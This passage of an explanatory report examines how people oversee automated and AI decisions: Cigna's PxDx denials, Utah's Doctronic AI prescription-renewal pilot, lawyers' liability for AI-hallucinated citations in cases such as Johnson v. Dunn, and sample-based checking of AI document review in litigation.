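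Neither SB 1120 nor the Medicare rules set a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. Signing for 50 unopened files would be hard to reconcile with either. But a medical director who opened each file for 20 seconds might technically comply, and an inspector would have no numerical limit to check against, such as the 100-slide limit for smear readers.

### Why few people appeal

Patients can appeal against a denial, and those who do often win. In 2023, the chair of a congressional committee cited figures for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which ProPublica reported. Members appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance, and about 80 percent of the refusals they appealed were overturned. People with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong was probably lower. But about 16 percent of all refusals were overturned,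 and some that nobody appealed may also have been wrong.

Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If 80 percent of those appeals succeeded, they would correct 12,000 out of 300,000 denials, and nobody would review the 285,000 that went unchallenged. The national appeal rate is even lower. PBS News Hour reported that customers appealed only about 0.2 percent of the more than 49 million denials in federal data for 2021.

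People who still need a procedure have a strong reason to fight a refusal, but PxDx was mostly used for tests and treatments that patients had already had and that cost a few hundred dollars. Former employees said Cigna knew many patients would pay the bill to avoid the hassle. Denial letters also tend to give vague explanations, which makes the denials hard to contest.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, contested Cigna's refusal to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he was short of vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Few patients have his medical knowledge or would persist for so long over $350.

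An insurer also keeps the money from wrong denials that nobody appeals, so it has little financial reason to look for them. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, said that from a cost perspective it makes sense to deny all such claims and see which ones come back.

### How the AI in Utah renews a prescription

Doctronic, a health technology company, runs Utah's pilot under an agreement in which the state sets aside some of its rules for a year. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which all parties have signed despite its title, describes the procedure. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of their current medicine. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database of medicines that pharmacies have dispensed,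 then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system sends it to the pharmacy for another 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

The list of about 190 drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners, but excludes controlled substances and injectables. The system must pass a case to a doctor if it falls outside the guidelines, raises a safety concern or contains conflicting information, such as a more recent prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor.

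Like a robotaxi that requests help, the system can only escalate problems it detects. In JAMA Internal Medicine, Jaiswal and colleagues noted that public documents do not show that it has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. They wrote, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that this information matters most for long-term conditions, which are the kind the pilot covers. It argues that the pilot's drug list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that, according to Nonalgorithmic, requires blood tests for safe use, and the memorandum itself proposes a blood test for patients on one of the listed diuretics.

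The state makes a better argument when it compares the pilot with ordinary practice. In many clinics, the covering doctor approves a queue of renewal requests with little individual review. About 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and people who run out of medicine can also come to harm. A careful AI could well be safer than a hurried doctor or a missed renewal, but the pilot has to show that this system is safer.

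### Fewer checks as the system proves itself

The agreement reduces the checking in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the first threshold applies separately to each class of medicine. That is sensible, because an AI that handles cholesterol drugs well may handle blood thinners poorly. But the classes are broad. The cardiovascular class includes both common blood pressure tablets and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat that the state, in its memorandum, wanted off the list. The AI could pass its first 250 cases in this class with hardly any of them involving flecainide.

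In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic says it will check only 10 percent of cases in the second phase, but the signed agreement requires checks on all of them. The state can amend the agreement in writing, though this would be a large reduction in checking. At seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of these recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. Either the first or the second doctor approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals, the figure Doctronic has publicised. But a second opinion that the company seeks only after a disagreement can only raise the score, so 91 percent is the fairer measure of agreement. Some of the first doctors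 may have been too cautious, though, and two doctors wouldn't always agree with each other either.

Doctors also thought that 31 percent of the AI's refusals were overly cautious, and Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. Approving more may be right for patients, but the earlier reviews would then be of an old version of the system, so the count of reviewed cases should start again after a significant change.

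The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score that the AI must reach before doctors check fewer of its decisions. A stricter version would set a maximum rate of serious errors for each class of medicine and require a return to full review if the rate later rises. Even if the AI made no errors in 250 renewals, its true error rate could still be about 1 percent.

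Nonalgorithmic reports that by September, Doctronic had received 2,317 renewal requests and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals they reviewed, two doctors both disagreed with the AI on safety grounds, which is more than 2 percent if doctors reviewed every completed renewal. A doctor who reviews a renewal beforehand can stop it. In the later phase, when doctors sample 5 to 10 percent of renewals afterward, they would on average see about one of those 13, possibly after the patient had finished a month's supply.

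These figures come from the company and its own doctors, and the state is only now having ten volunteer clinicians review them. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is only mildly reassuring because there were so few renewals.

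In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which the board had learned about only after the launch. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state refused, saying the system was "operating safely at the standard of care". In October, the state approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026).

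### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Each renewal can carry the name of a doctor who has never spoken to the patient. Utah's licensing division promised not to discipline doctors solely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI decides. Under the agreement, Doctronic is responsible for operating and monitoring the system, and harmed patients keep their right to sue.

The company's terms of service make that right harder to use. Under the terms the state reviewed in May, there was no doctor–patient relationship, the company was not liable for malpractice, and damages were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memorandum proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals, but in an article published at the end of August, Jaiswal and colleagues still found a cap and a requirement for individual arbitration. Doctronic does have malpractice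 insurance for its AI. Stanford's Michelle Mello says in the law school's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts have not worked out who is liable in such cases, mostly because the question has not yet come before them.

### Cigna and Utah compared

| | Cigna's PxDx | Utah's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone record how deeply doctors review? | Cigna counted cases per doctor, but patients saw only a signature | Doctronic logs the AI's steps and reports how often doctors agree, but need not record how long they look |
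| Does review thin only after measured performance? | No, doctors skipped the files as a matter of routine | Partly, since doctors measure performance first but the AI has no pass mark to reach |
| Can the reviewer disagree? | In theory, but without the information to do so | Yes, and reviewers often do, although they work for Doctronic |
| Can the patient appeal? | Yes, to Cigna and then to an independent reviewer | Patients can ask for a doctor or complain to the state |

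The doctors' disagreements are the best evidence that they actually review cases in Utah. They asked for more information in 9 percent of cases, which people who click through batches do not do. This evidence will weaken if the AI improves, because careful and careless reviewers will then both agree with almost everything. Doctronic could tell them apart by recording which parts of a case the doctor opened and for how long, and by mixing a few made-up unsafe renewals in with the real ones.

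Appeals are much less useful in Utah than at Cigna, because the dangerous error in Utah is a wrong approval. Patients whom Cigna wrongly refused got a bill, which gave them a reason to appeal. A patient whose unsafe prescription the AI renews gets what she asked for and has no reason to complain unless she falls ill and someone connects the illness with the medicine. Once doctors stop checking every renewal, finding these errors will depend largely on the monthly sample. At the pace of the first nine months, a sample of 5 to 10 percent would be three to seven renewals a month across all 190 drugs.

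## Law firms: partners answering for work they did not do

Partners in law firms routinely put their names to other people's work, and did so long before AI. A partner co-owns the firm, brings in clients and answers to them. Associates, the salaried lawyers below, do much of the research and drafting, with help from paralegals and other non-lawyers. People call this structure a pyramid because one partner can keep several associates busy. Clients get some of the partner's judgement, but cheaper staff spend most of the hours on their work, and clients rely on the partner to vouch for all of it.

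### What a supervising lawyer has to do

States adopt the American Bar Association's (ABA) model rules of professional conduct, often with changes. In North Dakota's version, *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers, and Supervisory Lawyers* (North Dakota Courts, 2006) requires partners to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give "reasonable assurance" that all the firm's lawyers follow the rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows them.

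Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 5.1*, a supervisor answers for someone else's violation only if the supervisor ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or knew about it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. Military commanders answer for their troops on a broadly similar basis. The association's *Rule 5.3* sets matching duties for supervising assistants who are not lawyers. Sending everyone to ethics courses is not enough to meet these duties, according to the Minnesota State Bar Association's *Your ethical duty of supervision* (2019).

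Signing a court filing creates a stricter duty. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to a federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law. The Supreme Court has called this duty a "personal, nondelegable responsibility".

A firm can write one policy for a thousand lawyers, but each signed filing needs its own inquiry, so doubling the number of filings doubles the checking.

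In July 2024, the ABA applied the existing rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. According to a guide by the legal data company Vaquill (2026), lawyers who rely on an AI tool's output without an appropriate degree of independent verification could breach their duty of competence. How much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. Vaquill (2026) notes in a separate article that the opinion gives no number, so each firm has to work out its own process.

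### How many juniors one expert can serve

The economist Luis Garicano modelled organisations of this kind in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, juniors learn to answer common questions and pass the rest up to an expert, because teaching every junior the answers to rare questions would be expensive and most of that knowledge would go unused.

Suppose a junior spends one unit of time on each question. Juniors pass up a share q of their questions, and each of these costs the expert a share h of a unit. One junior then takes up h × q of the expert's time, so the expert can serve

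**number of juniors = 1 ÷ (h × q)**

If the unit of time is a ten-hour day, h = 0.1 means the expert needs an hour per question. If juniors refer one question in five to the expert (q = 0.2), each junior takes up an average of 12 minutes of the expert's day, and 50 juniors fill the day.

In practice, partners usually have a few associates each, far fewer than 50. They also have to find clients, and an expert who is busy all day is a bottleneck, as with the robot operators. If the expert should be busy at most 70 percent of the time, the limit falls from 50 to 35.

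The formula also leaves out time for checking the answers that juniors did not pass up, though the person who signs has to think about those too. If the expert spends half an hour on each of them, a junior takes up 36 minutes of the expert's day instead of 12, and the limit falls from 50 juniors to 16. If the expert checks only a tenth of them, the limit is 41. For a partner who signs everything, reviewing these answers can therefore take more time than dealing with the difficult questions.

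For *Managerial Leverage Is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (2007), Garicano and Thomas Hubbard looked for this pattern in data on thousands of law offices from the 1992 US Census of Services. In larger markets, where lawyers specialise more, a larger share of lawyers worked in hierarchies and there were more associates per partner. That fits the model, since specialised knowledge is worth more if an expert can apply it to many cases. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* (2016), they estimated that hierarchies raised lawyers' output by at least 30 percent. The estimate depends on their model and on lawyers' earnings, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the additional work contained.

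Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs add AI to such a hierarchy in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). If autonomous AI has only basic knowledge, it takes over routine questions and people move towards the exceptions. More advanced AI pushes people back towards routine work, because it can handle the exceptions too. Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, whereas AI that can only advise benefits the least knowledgeable.

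The first case sounds a lot like a partner with dozens of AI associates. But both models assume that a worker, human or AI, can tell when a question is too hard for it.

### When the junior does not know what it does not know

Suppose a fifth of all questions are too hard for the juniors, but they recognise only half of these. They then refer 10 percent of their questions to the expert instead of 20, so the formula gives 100 juniors per expert instead of 50. Of every 100 questions, the expert answers ten and the juniors get another ten wrong, yet the firm appears to have doubled its productivity. The fan-out formula for robots failed in the same way when robots did not request help they needed.

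An associate who can't find a case to support an argument usually comes back without one, so the partner knows there is a problem. A chatbot may instead invent a case, which lawyers call a "hallucination". The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) recounts that one of the invented cases named a real judge, Patrick Higginbotham, as a member of the panel, and that its citation to a volume of real decisions led to a different case.

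Citations should be an easy test for human review, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case in a few minutes without relying on the chatbot's own estimate of its accuracy.

### *Johnson v. Dunn*, person by person

Frankie Johnson, a prisoner in Alabama, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prisons. In May 2025, Dunn's lawyers at the firm Butler Snow filed two routine motions, one for permission to question Johnson under oath and one to make him answer written questions and hand over documents. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) lists five false citations, four in the first motion and one in the second. Johnson's lawyers noticed them and told the court.

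| Who | What they did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| William Cranford, "of counsel" (neither partner nor associate) | Drafted both motions, checked his supervisor's additions only for language and typing errors, then signed and filed | Sanctioned |
| Matthew Reeves, partner and assistant head of the practice group | Reviewed both drafts and added citations from ChatGPT without looking them up | Sanctioned |
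| William Lunsford, partner and head of the group | Did not review the first motion, skimmed the second, and let Cranford put his name on both | Sanctioned |
| Daniel Chism, associate | Received drafts by email but did not work on them; his name was on the first motion | Released |
| Lynette Potter, lawyer at the firm | Knew nothing about the motions; Cranford put her name on the second by mistake | Released |
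| Butler Snow, the firm | Had warned its lawyers about AI errors since June 2023 and required permission and full checks | Released |

Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded the three sanctioned lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. She wrote that if the modest fines other courts had imposed were effective, "there would not be so many cases to cite."

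Reeves, a senior partner, added the false citations while he was supposed to be reviewing, and Cranford, the lawyer below him, let them through. This is surprising because senior lawyers are normally the ones who catch their juniors' mistakes. Cranford told the court that he did not usually check citations that Reeves or Lunsford added. In the first motion, Reeves's additions appeared as tracked changes, so Cranford could see exactly which citations were new.

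Lunsford replied within about 15 minutes of receiving the second motion, and explained that he would have read it more carefully if Reeves had not already reviewed it. Each motion carried four lawyers' names, and none of the four had looked up the new citations. Similarly, in Skitka's cockpit experiment, a second crew member made no difference to the number of missed events.

There was some basis for this trust. Lunsford said that he and Reeves normally took citations from earlier briefs, where they knew the authority existed. After the scandal, 28 lawyers from another firm checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings involving the five lawyers since April 2023. They found no other invented ones, so someone who trusted a colleague's citation would have been wrong roughly once in 500 times. But the trust depended on where the citations came from, and Cranford and Lunsford did not know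 that Reeves had taken some from ChatGPT.

The firm's permission rule did not reveal it either. Lawyers needed written approval from the head of their group to use ChatGPT for legal research, and Lunsford had never received a request. He also said he had not known of any lawyer using AI for filings. If no one asks for approval, everyone may be obeying the rule or people may be ignoring it, and a manager can't tell which without checking some of the work.

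The audited filings contained about seven citations each. At three minutes per citation, confirming that every case in an average filing exists would take 22 minutes, or about 120 hours for all 330 filings. Lack of time therefore explains little here, although Reeves sent one of his revisions at 2:45 on a Sunday morning. Nobody checked the citations because each lawyer assumed that it was someone else's job. Butler Snow has since promised to confirm the existence, accuracy and relevance of every citation before filing.

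The judge faulted Lunsford for neither verifying the motions nor asking anyone else to, and for trying to get out of the hearing within hours of her order to explain the citations. She did not punish him simply for being the boss. Her reasoning suggests that a partner can delegate the checking, but has to make sure that somebody does it and remains responsible for the result.

Butler Snow might have had more trouble getting released if the motion had not concerned discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Rule 11 doesn't apply to discovery motions, so the judge had to use the court's inherent powers and find conduct "tantamount to bad faith". Rule 11 doesn't always require that finding, and under it a firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations.

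Judges differ on how to treat lawyers who put their names to other people's work. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming federal court sanctioned lawyers who had not received the motion before it was filed under their names. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers in violation over AI-generated citations but fined only two. The third, a local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility anyway.

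### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious firms, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained AI hallucinations. Andrew Dietderich, a partner, explained what had happened in a letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026). Before the firm's lawyers can use generative AI, they must complete two training modules that teach them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual also requires them to check every citation independently.

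Whoever prepared the motion did not follow these rules. The firm's general procedure for reviewing citations also missed the errors. Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them.

The attached schedule corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion. Many of the corrections are to page numbers, dates or quotations for cases that do exist. To catch these errors, a reviewer has to open the decision and read the passage, not just confirm that the case exists. The firm thought some of the errors were partly or wholly human, and it found more in other documents that it did not blame on AI. So the citation review had weaknesses that would have mattered even without AI.

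Dietderich took responsibility but did not say who had drafted the motion, used AI or reviewed the citations, so a person-by-person account like the one from Alabama is impossible. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, described the mistake as "clearly the handiwork of an associate", on the grounds that nobody pays a partner $2,500 an hour for legal research. That is a guess, and the same guess would have been wrong in Alabama. The judge knows whom to hold responsible, but other firms can't learn from the letter where the checking failed.

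*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece on the European Commission's Futurium forum, argues that if lawyers this good miss invented cases, no human review of AI output can work. One failure doesn't establish that, because it doesn't show how many filings the firm checked successfully. The people who caught the errors were also human reviewers.

Those reviewers had an advantage over the firm's own, because they were looking for weaknesses in someone else's work and their client stood to gain if they found any. Few other people who oversee AI have an expert opponent checking their work, and lawyers don't always have one either. Opposing lawyers don't see a confidential memo to a client, so a false citation there could go unnoticed for years.

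### More than 2,300 cases, and perhaps a decline

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. By late November 2026 it held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In Britain, a barrister's tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

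Most of the cases do not involve a supervising partner, because people representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American cases in the database when Vaquill analysed it on 12 October. Lawyers were involved in 587. Cases with lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The database does not record firm size, so it can't show whether hierarchical firms do better than lawyers who work alone.

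More recently, the number of cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, which is on pace for about 200. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

He may be right, but a court decision can come months after the filing, so the database may still be missing entries for recent quarters. It also includes only errors that somebody noticed and a court discussed. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the counts cannot give an error rate.

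The errors may also be getting harder to see. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation from February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or statements of law. If errors have shifted from a kind that any opponent can find in minutes to a kind that takes careful reading, part of the decline in reported cases could come from a lower detection rate rather than fewer errors.

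### Where the next partners come from

Lawyers need no special expertise to check whether a case exists, but they do need it to judge whether the case supports an argument. They traditionally gain that expertise as associates, by doing research that partners correct. If AI does that research, a firm needs fewer associates now and may have too few experienced reviewers later.

A firm with 100 partners who each stay for 25 years needs four new partners a year. If one associate in five makes partner, it has to hire 20 associates a year. If AI lets it hire only ten, at the same promotion rate it will get two new partners a year and eventually shrink to 50. If associates take eight years to make partner, the shortage will not appear for eight years, and training replacements would take another eight.

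The firm could promote two associates in five instead, but then it couldn't be as selective. It could hire partners from its rivals, but that would only move the shortage elsewhere. Or it may manage with 50 partners, if AI increases the number of cases each can handle well. Garicano's formula makes that look easier than it is because it leaves out most of the reviewing, as the last few cases show.

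Experiments suggest that how learners use AI matters. Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025) reports a test with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17 percent lower than them on a later exam taken without AI. Another group, whose chatbot was designed to give hints instead of answers, did even better in practice and about as well on the exam as the students who had practised without AI.

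A few sessions of school mathematics are very different from eight years in a law firm, but the first result gives some support to Mitchell and colleagues' worry that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills to oversee it. The second suggests that this isn't inevitable.

Future lawyers are already learning with AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates (law students working at a firm over the summer) used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Some law schools, including Berkeley, now bar AI for most coursework. The survey doesn't show whether the students let AI do the research or used it to test their own, and the Turkish experiment suggests this makes a big difference.

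Review can be good training if the associate reads every cited decision and decides whether it supports the argument, because this practises much the same skill as finding the decisions unaided. Associates learn very little from only confirming that the cases exist. Firms could also have them research some questions without AI and compare the results, much as the radiologists in the Swedish trial kept reading some scans without it. Partners would then have to spend time correcting work that AI could have done faster, and clients may not want to pay for that.

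## Litigation document review: checking a large pile by sample

A law firm can look up every citation in a brief, but in a large lawsuit it can't read every document that might matter. Each side in an American civil case can demand documents about the dispute from the other, and a big company may have to search millions of emails and files. Its lawyers let software pick out the documents worth reading, then read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many relevant documents the software missed.

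Lawyers call this technology-assisted review, or TAR. In the older versions, they label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software uses these labels to rank the rest. The lawyers read from the top of the ranking and stop when relevant documents become rare. In 2011, Grossman and Cormack published an experiment in which two such methods did at least as well as people reading everything, with a tiny fraction of the effort.

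A year later, Andrew Peck, then a federal judge in New York, wrote the first court opinion approving TAR. Peck (2026) recalls in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* that the approval depended on a reasonable process with proper quality control.

### Estimating what the lawyers missed

Suppose a company collects a million documents. Its lawyers read the 100,000 that software ranks highest, find 40,000 relevant ones and discard the remaining 900,000 unread. Reading the discarded documents at one minute each would take 15,000 hours. The lawyers instead read a random sample of 1,500 of them in 25 hours and find six relevant ones.

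The share of discarded documents that are relevant is the elusion rate, here 6 ÷ 1,500 = 0.4 percent. Applied to the whole pile, that makes about 3,600 missed documents. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review found:

**recall = 40,000 ÷ (40,000 + 3,600) = 92 percent**

Another random sample might easily have contained three or ten relevant documents. The 95 percent confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.15 to 0.87 percent, which means between 1,300 and 7,800 missed documents and a recall between 84 and 97 percent. To make the interval half as wide, the lawyers would have to read a sample about four times as large.

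Many samples are smaller than this. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, an article from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives the example of a 383-document sample from a discarded pile of 100,000. Five of the sampled documents are relevant, so the whole pile could contain from 400 to 3,000 relevant documents.

A review can also have a low elusion rate and still miss many of the relevant documents. In July 2026, the two sides in *James v. Cerebras* agreed on rules for AI review under which they expect an elusion rate of no more than 3 percent, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). In the example above, 3 percent would mean 27,000 missed documents and a recall of only 60 percent. If only 3 percent of a collection is relevant, software that discards documents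 at random will on average meet the target.

### No errors in the sample

If a share p of the discarded documents is relevant, the chance that a random sample of n contains no relevant ones is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So if a sample of n cases contains no errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Had the lawyers found nothing relevant in their 1,500 documents, the elusion rate could still be as high as 0.2 percent, or 1,800 documents.

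By the same rule, a reviewer has to examine about 300,000 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error that occurs once in 100,000 cases. At a minute per case, that takes 5,000 hours. A sample of 1,500 cases has a 1.5 percent chance of containing such an error.

Random sampling is therefore a poor way to look for errors that are rare but disastrous. An organisation can search for them where they seem most likely, or test the system on made-up cases designed to provoke them, although such tests don't show how often the errors occur in practice. The organisation can also reduce the harm an error causes. For example, lawyers worry about accidentally handing over a confidential letter between lawyer and client. Under the Cerebras rules, a party that does so doesn't lose the right to keep the letter confidential, although the other side may already have read it.

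Even when errors are common, a random sample only estimates how many there are. The lawyers can hand over the six relevant documents they found and search for similar ones, but they don't know which of the remaining documents are the other 3,600 or so relevant ones, and one of those might be an email that would have decided the case.

### When the reviewer is wrong too

The calculation so far assumes that whoever reads the sample makes no mistakes. If that person recognises only 70 percent of relevant documents, a sample in which they found six probably contained eight or nine. The estimate of missed documents then rises from 3,600 to about 5,100, and recall falls to 89 percent. A reviewer who marks too many documents as relevant makes the estimate of missed documents too high.

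It is just as uncertain how many of the 40,000 documents that the lawyers found are relevant. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, examined data from a test on 45,004 documents from an opioid archive. Junior lawyers had rejected 34 percent of the documents that a subject expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61 percent of those the junior lawyers had accepted. If an expert rejected the same share of the 40,000, only 15,600 would remain. Recall would then be 81 percent instead of 92, even if the estimate of 3,600 missed documents were right. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* therefore recommends also sampling the documents that people have read.

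Experts also disagree with each other, and with their own earlier judgments, about which documents are relevant. Cormack and Grossman compare reviewers by dividing the number of documents that both call relevant by the number that at least one does. In earlier studies, this overlap was 0.16 to 0.35 between professional reviewers, and 0.60 to 0.81 when one expert judged the same documents at two different times. Some disagreement is reasonable, because a request for "documents about pricing" can be interpreted in different ways. But it means that an estimate of recall depends partly on how much two people agree.

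### Stratified and blind samples

With a simple random sample, reviewers spend most of their time on documents that are obviously irrelevant. In a stratified sample, the lawyers divide the pile into groups, sample each separately and weight the results by group size.

Suppose 3,000 of the 3,600 missed documents are among the 100,000 that the software ranked just below the cut-off, and the other 600 are scattered among the remaining 800,000. If the lawyers draw 750 documents from each group, they will find about 23 missed documents on average instead of six. The margin of error for their estimate of the total will also be about 30 percent smaller. They still have to draw from the bottom group, because if they checked only borderline documents, they would never find a category of relevant documents that the software ranks last.

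Stratification helps to choose the documents, but knowing where they came from can still bias the reviewer. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Investigators found that Hans answered correctly only if the questioner knew the answer, because he was picking up unintended cues. A lawyer who knows a document comes from the discarded pile has a similar cue, as does someone re-reading smears a colleague has called negative. The lawyer may also prefer to find nothing, since a bad result means more work and an unhappy client.

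In a blind review, the lawyers mix documents from all groups and hide the earlier decisions. Including documents from the relevant group may also improve the detection rate, because relevant documents are then more common than in the original sample, where they were one in 250.

### The protocol in the chicken case

Magistrate Judge Gilbert's (2018) order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* combines these methods. Buyers had accused American chicken producers of fixing prices, and the order set out how each side had to check its search for documents. Maura Grossman, whom the court had appointed as special master to help manage the case, also signed it.

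A party that used technology-assisted review had to draw a sample of 3,000 documents: 500 that its review had identified as relevant, 500 that a person had read and called irrelevant, and 2,000 that nobody had read. A lawyer who knew the subject then reviewed them all without knowing which group each document came from or its earlier label. A party that had people read everything also had to check 3,000 documents, which seems fair given how often human reviewers disagree.

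The table applies the order's method to the example of a million documents, with invented results.

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant according to the expert | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, called relevant | 40,000 | 500 | 400 | 32,000 |
| Read, called irrelevant | 60,000 | 500 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Never read | 900,000 | 2,000 | 8 | 3,600 |

Estimated recall is 32,000 ÷ (32,000 + 1,200 + 3,600) = 87 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 79 to 92 percent. The elusion rate is still 0.4 percent, but recall is five points lower than before because the expert disagreed with some of the earlier decisions. The expert would find 418 relevant documents among the 3,000, or about one in seven.

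The order treats a recall of about 70 to 80 percent as consistent with a good review. Grossman and Cormack write that even an expert who read everything would reach only about 65 percent if a second expert judged the results. The content of the missed documents also counts, since one email about prices matters more than ten copies of a newsletter. The party had to give its opponent copies of the relevant documents it had missed, apart from confidential ones, so that both sides could see whether these contained anything new and important. If many did, the review had to continue.

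The protocol doesn't cover documents that a party removed before the review began, for example by searching for keywords. It assumes the parties have already made sure the collection is complete. This gap can be large, because losses compound from one stage to the next. In an example by Grossman and Cormack, keywords keep 70 percent of the relevant documents, the software finds 80 percent of those, and human reviewers recognise 75 percent of the ones it finds. The overall recall is then 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42 percent.

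### Courts on generative AI

Generative AI tools don't need labelled examples. Lawyers write a prompt describing what makes a document relevant, and the tool applies that description to each document. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* explains that one of these tools, Relativity aiR, returns a recommendation, a reason for it and citations to the text. The lawyers can then let the AI make the final decision instead of reading the highest-ranked documents themselves.

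LinkedIn did this in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a class action in California. It first used 25 search strings to narrow its files to 204,444 documents, and people checked samples of the AI's decisions. In the summer of 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler treated the tool as a form of TAR and rejected the plaintiffs' objections. Peck calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. But the plaintiffs had objected only to the search strings and the lack of information about errors, not to the use of AI, so the judge did not have to decide whether the AI was good enough.

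The plaintiffs wanted to see LinkedIn's elusion estimates and error rates. Beeler refused, because a party that wants to investigate the other side's search must show a "specific deficiency", and "mere speculation" is not enough (order quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery*, 2026). Without this rule, lawyers could spend years arguing about each other's searches. But a deficiency is hard to show when only the other side has the documents that would reveal it. The chicken order seems to handle this problem better, because it gave the opponent the recall estimate automatically.

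Other judges have required more. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that within days of the LinkedIn decision, a court in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the documents its reviewers had marked irrelevant when training its TAR software. The Federal Trade Commission had objected to the scope of what Uber was producing. A year earlier, in a different case, a court had let Uber check samples of opposing lawyers' decisions about social media posts, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*.

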